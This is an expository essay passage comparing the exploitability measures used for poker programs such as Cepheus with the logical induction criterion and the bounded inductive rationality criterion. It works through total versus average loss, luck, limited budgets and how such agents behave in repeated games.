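The proof by Garrabrant and colleagues covers every polynomial-time trader, whereas a poker program's win against LBR shows only that LBR does not beat it. Lisý and Bowling suggest that a strategy that does substantially better against LBR is likely to be closer to an equilibrium. That is a reasonable guess when nothing else is known, but relying on it is risky, because ARMAC beat one version of LBR heavily and lost to another.

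Cepheus's exploitability figure of 0.986 mbb/g also covers opponents that nobody has written, but calculating it exactly requires examining the finished strategy. The proof for logical inductors relies on how the program chooses its prices, so it doesn't require inspecting the prices.

The drawback is that no record of past prices can show whether a reasoner meets the criterion. Any such record is finite, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one if its prices change on any finite number of days. In poker, by contrast, one long match against LBR can be enough to show that a strategy is badly exploitable.

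The proof also gives little protection early on. The kth trader on the construction's list has no effect until day k. If the list orders programs by length, a 100-bit program, only about a dozen characters long, may not be included until around day 10^30, because there are about 10^30 strings of that length. A better list could put the most dangerous traders first, but whoever made it would have to know which traders those were.

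### Loss per hand and total loss

Poker researchers measure average loss per hand, while the logical induction criterion only requires each trader's total gain to stay bounded. The two standards can rank players in opposite orders. Suppose player A loses 0.001 points per round forever, player B loses one point per round for a million rounds and then nothing, and player C loses 1/√n points in round n.

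| | Lost after a million rounds | Lost after a billion | Lost after a trillion | Long-run loss per round | Limit on total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 0.001 | None |
| B | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million | 0 | 1 million |
| C | 2,000 | 63,000 | 2 million | 0 | None |

You would rather be A than B in any match shorter than a billion rounds, but A fails a standard based on total loss and B meets it.

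Cepheus is in A's position. A best response to Cepheus wins an average of 986,000 big blinds over a billion hands, and its average total winnings grow without limit as play continues. The same is true for every fixed strategy that is not an exact equilibrium. Cepheus and a player who always folds would therefore both fail a standard based on total loss, even though the player who always folds is about 760 times as exploitable.

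C represents a common kind of guarantee for learning algorithms, including counterfactual regret minimization. Under this guarantee, the average loss after T rounds is at most proportional to 1/√T, so the total loss can still grow without limit. The logical induction criterion is stricter.

A logical inductor resembles B, except that nobody can say in advance how long the period of losses will last. It may lose heavily to a particular trader for longer than anyone will ever run it and still meet the criterion.

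Garrabrant and colleagues' proof that a logical inductor learns frequencies links average profit to total profit. Suppose that one digit of π in ten is a 7, with no pattern that a fast program could find, but the reasoner keeps pricing "the nth digit is a 7" at 9 cents. A trader that waits for each share to be settled before buying the next makes an average of one cent per share, so its total profit reaches $10,000 over a million shares and keeps growing without limit. Bad luck may cause losses early on, but these stop once the frequency of 7s settles down. Any lasting average profit, however small, therefore amounts to exploitation.

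### Where luck gets in the way

Poker cards are dealt at random, whereas the digits of π are fixed, so it is unclear what "limited risk" should mean for a poker player.

Consider the best response to Cepheus, which wins an average of 0.000986 big blinds per hand, with a standard deviation of about 5. Over endless play, its total winnings pass every limit with probability one. They may fall a long way first, however. If we treat the running total as a random walk, the chance that it is ever L big blinds below zero is approximately

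e^(−2μL/σ²),

where μ is the average win per hand and σ is the standard deviation. The opponent has about a 50% chance of being 8,800 big blinds behind at some point, and about a 5% chance of being 38,000 behind. The probability never reaches zero, however large L is.

If exploitation required one limit on losses that held for every possible run of cards, the best response would not exploit Cepheus. Even a player who always calls would not count as exploited, because an opponent who goes all-in with the better hand can still lose any number of times in a row. A player who always folds would count as exploited, since an opponent who raises every hand takes the blinds without risk. If we instead judged each run of cards separately, the best response would exploit Cepheus with probability one.

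A more sensible translation gives the opponent a limited budget and ends play when the budget is gone. With a budget of 8,800 big blinds, the best response to Cepheus has about an even chance of going broke, and otherwise it wins without limit. An opponent has no average edge against an exact equilibrium strategy when positions alternate. A standard result about fair games then implies that an opponent with a limited budget has zero probability of winning without limit. We could therefore say that a poker strategy passes if no opponent with a limited budget has any chance of unlimited winnings, in which case an equilibrium strategy passes and Cepheus fails.

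Garrabrant and colleagues mention a similar adjustment for a variant of their theory in which traders cannot see the prices. The traders instead draw random truth values, with each sentence true with probability equal to its price. Because these traders depend on chance, the requirement becomes that they "almost surely" (with probability one) do not exploit the market.

### Who moves last

After a poker developer finishes a program, other people search for a strategy that exploits it, using as much computing power as they can get. In logical induction, the reasoner moves after the traders and uses more computation than any trader it has to resist.

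A player with far more computation can still lose to an opponent who chooses a strategy second. Cepheus took about 900 core-years to produce, while the exact best response calculation for limit hold'em took 76 processor-days in 2011, less than 1/4,000 as much computation. The best response still wins because it is calculated against a strategy that can no longer change.

A trader written after the logical inductor's program was finished gains no advantage from coming later, because the inductor's list already included every trader that runs in polynomial time. The improved versions of KataGo, by contrast, lost to newly trained attackers. The logical inductor's protection depends on excluding slower traders, and nobody can impose a similar limit on the people who attack a poker program.

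In principle, a poker program can play the same equilibrium strategy forever, without adjusting to its opponents. A logical inductor has to keep revising its prices, because there is no equivalent set of final prices that a computer could find. For a theory such as Peano arithmetic, no program can price every theorem at $1 and every unprovable sentence below $1, because such a program would decide which sentences are provable.

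### A similar criterion for choices

Setting prices also differs from playing a game, where the defender has to choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) proposes a criterion for choices that was partly inspired by logical induction. In each of a series of decisions, the agent picks one of the available options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given.

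In place of traders, there are "hypotheses", which are programs that recommend an option in each round and promise a certain reward for it. The class of hypotheses might be every program that runs within a given time limit. A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA) meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** Over the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than the rewards it receives.
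- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have grounds for rejecting it. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

The shortfall in the second condition comes from the hypothesis's record,

Σ (reward − promise), summed over the tests so far,

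which must go to minus infinity over the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis.

Suppose each decision is between a certain reward of 0.4 and a reward equal to a binary digit of π that is too remote to calculate. One hypothesis always recommends the certain reward and promises 0.4. The reward always matches the promise, so the agent cannot keep rejecting this hypothesis and must eventually estimate at least 0.4. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. If the digits are as unpredictable as they seem, tests of this hypothesis yield 0.5 on average, so the agent's estimate must rise to at least 0.49. Hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on raise the estimate towards 0.5. Because the agent may not overestimate, it must then receive 0.5 on average, which requires choosing the digit almost every time.

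Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so one that has lost its wealth can eventually bid again.

This agent needs much less extra computation than a logical inductor. If the hypotheses take time proportional to g(t) in round t, the agent can run in time g(t) × q(t), where q grows as slowly as one likes. The agent's own running time cannot be proportional to g(t), because a hypothesis could then compute the agent's choice, recommend a different one and promise the maximum reward, and the agent would never test it.

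The agent may still learn extremely slowly. In one of the paper's examples, hypothesis number i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. The allowances total about 24 over a million rounds, so the agent overestimates by at most 0.000024 per round on average. But if hypothesis 1 reliably earns 0.5 and only hypothesis 100 can earn 0.9, hypothesis 100 must accumulate more than 0.5 before it can win an auction, which takes about 10^2,171 rounds. Replacing n with √n in the allowance cuts this to about 6 million rounds, but raises the bound on average overestimation after a million rounds to 0.0033.

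The theory is closer to poker than to logical induction because it concerns average reward. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option always guarantees a certain reward, and a hypothesis in the class can identify both the option and the guarantee, the agent's average reward is at least that high in the long run. They describe this as protection against schemes for extracting money. It protects only the average, so the agent's total loss to such a scheme could still grow without limit, as player C's does.

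### What such agents do in games

Oesterheld and colleagues also consider two of these agents playing the same game against each other repeatedly, each trying to do well only in the current round. In the long run, each agent earns at least the most it could guarantee with a fixed action. In rock-paper-scissors, that guarantee is no better than losing every round, because every fixed move loses to another move. A player can guarantee the game's value of zero only by choosing at random.

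The paper also proves that if some pattern of play gives both players more than this minimum, a pair of such agents can settle arbitrarily close to that pattern. One agent could therefore lose about 99 games of rock-paper-scissors in every 100 and still meet the criterion. In the proof, whenever the losing agent tests a hypothesis that some move will earn more, the other agent responds with the move that beats it. The tested move then earns less than predicted, which gives the losing agent grounds for rejecting the hypothesis.

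An exploiter in poker may know the program's probabilities, but it does not know which action the program will draw next, so random play protects the program. The logical induction criterion allows for more powerful opponents that predict the choice itself, and it does not require an agent to randomize even when that would help.

Oesterheld and colleagues defend this choice with an example in which a predictor sets the rewards. Let p be the probability that the agent chooses the first option. That option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second pays p/4 more. An agent certain to choose the first option receives 0.75, while one certain to choose the second receives 0.25. A rule that minimizes regret (the shortfall from the better option) would pick the second, because the agent then has no regret.

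They also regard the wide range of possible outcomes as an advantage in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two BRIAs can learn to cooperate, while players that minimize regret end up defecting. They ask whether the frequencies of these agents' moves converge to an equilibrium in mixed strategies. The rock-paper-scissors case shows that they need not, so guaranteeing convergence would require further conditions on the agents.

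### One standard or two?

The first argument for a single standard is that the class of opponents is easy to change. Garrabrant and colleagues say their method works with any list of traders, and that the sentences could describe the pixels of a webcam image instead of mathematics. Oesterheld and colleagues likewise allow any set of hypotheses, such as all programs of eight megabytes. Either the traders or the hypotheses could include poker exploiters. Computational Nash equilibrium already combines polynomial-time opponents with average payoffs.

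The two standards also agree on which fixed strategies are flawed, provided that play never ends and we use the version with a limited budget. An opponent in the class with a lasting average edge has some chance of winning without limit, and if no opponent in the class has such an edge, none can win without limit.

The two standards would still differ on how much the flaw matters, which is usually what a poker researcher wants to know. Reducing exploitability from 37 mbb/g to 0.986 mbb/g was a major advance in limit hold'em, but both strategies fail if any lasting loss is disqualifying. The logical induction criterion has no scale for measuring the improvement. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, also notes that the theory of logical induction provides no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for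 various tasks.

Good probabilities also don't determine how to act. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that choosing the action with the highest expected value according to a logical inductor fails, because it requires sensible probabilities for what would happen if the agent took an action that it does not take. They conjecture that adding pseudorandom choices could turn logical inductors into BRIAs, but even that would not provide the protection that an equilibrium strategy gives in rock-paper-scissors.

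The case against a single standard is stronger when judging an actual program. A developer could prove that a poker program limits every polynomial-time opponent's total winnings and still not know whether, over the next billion hands, the program would lose less than a player who always folds.
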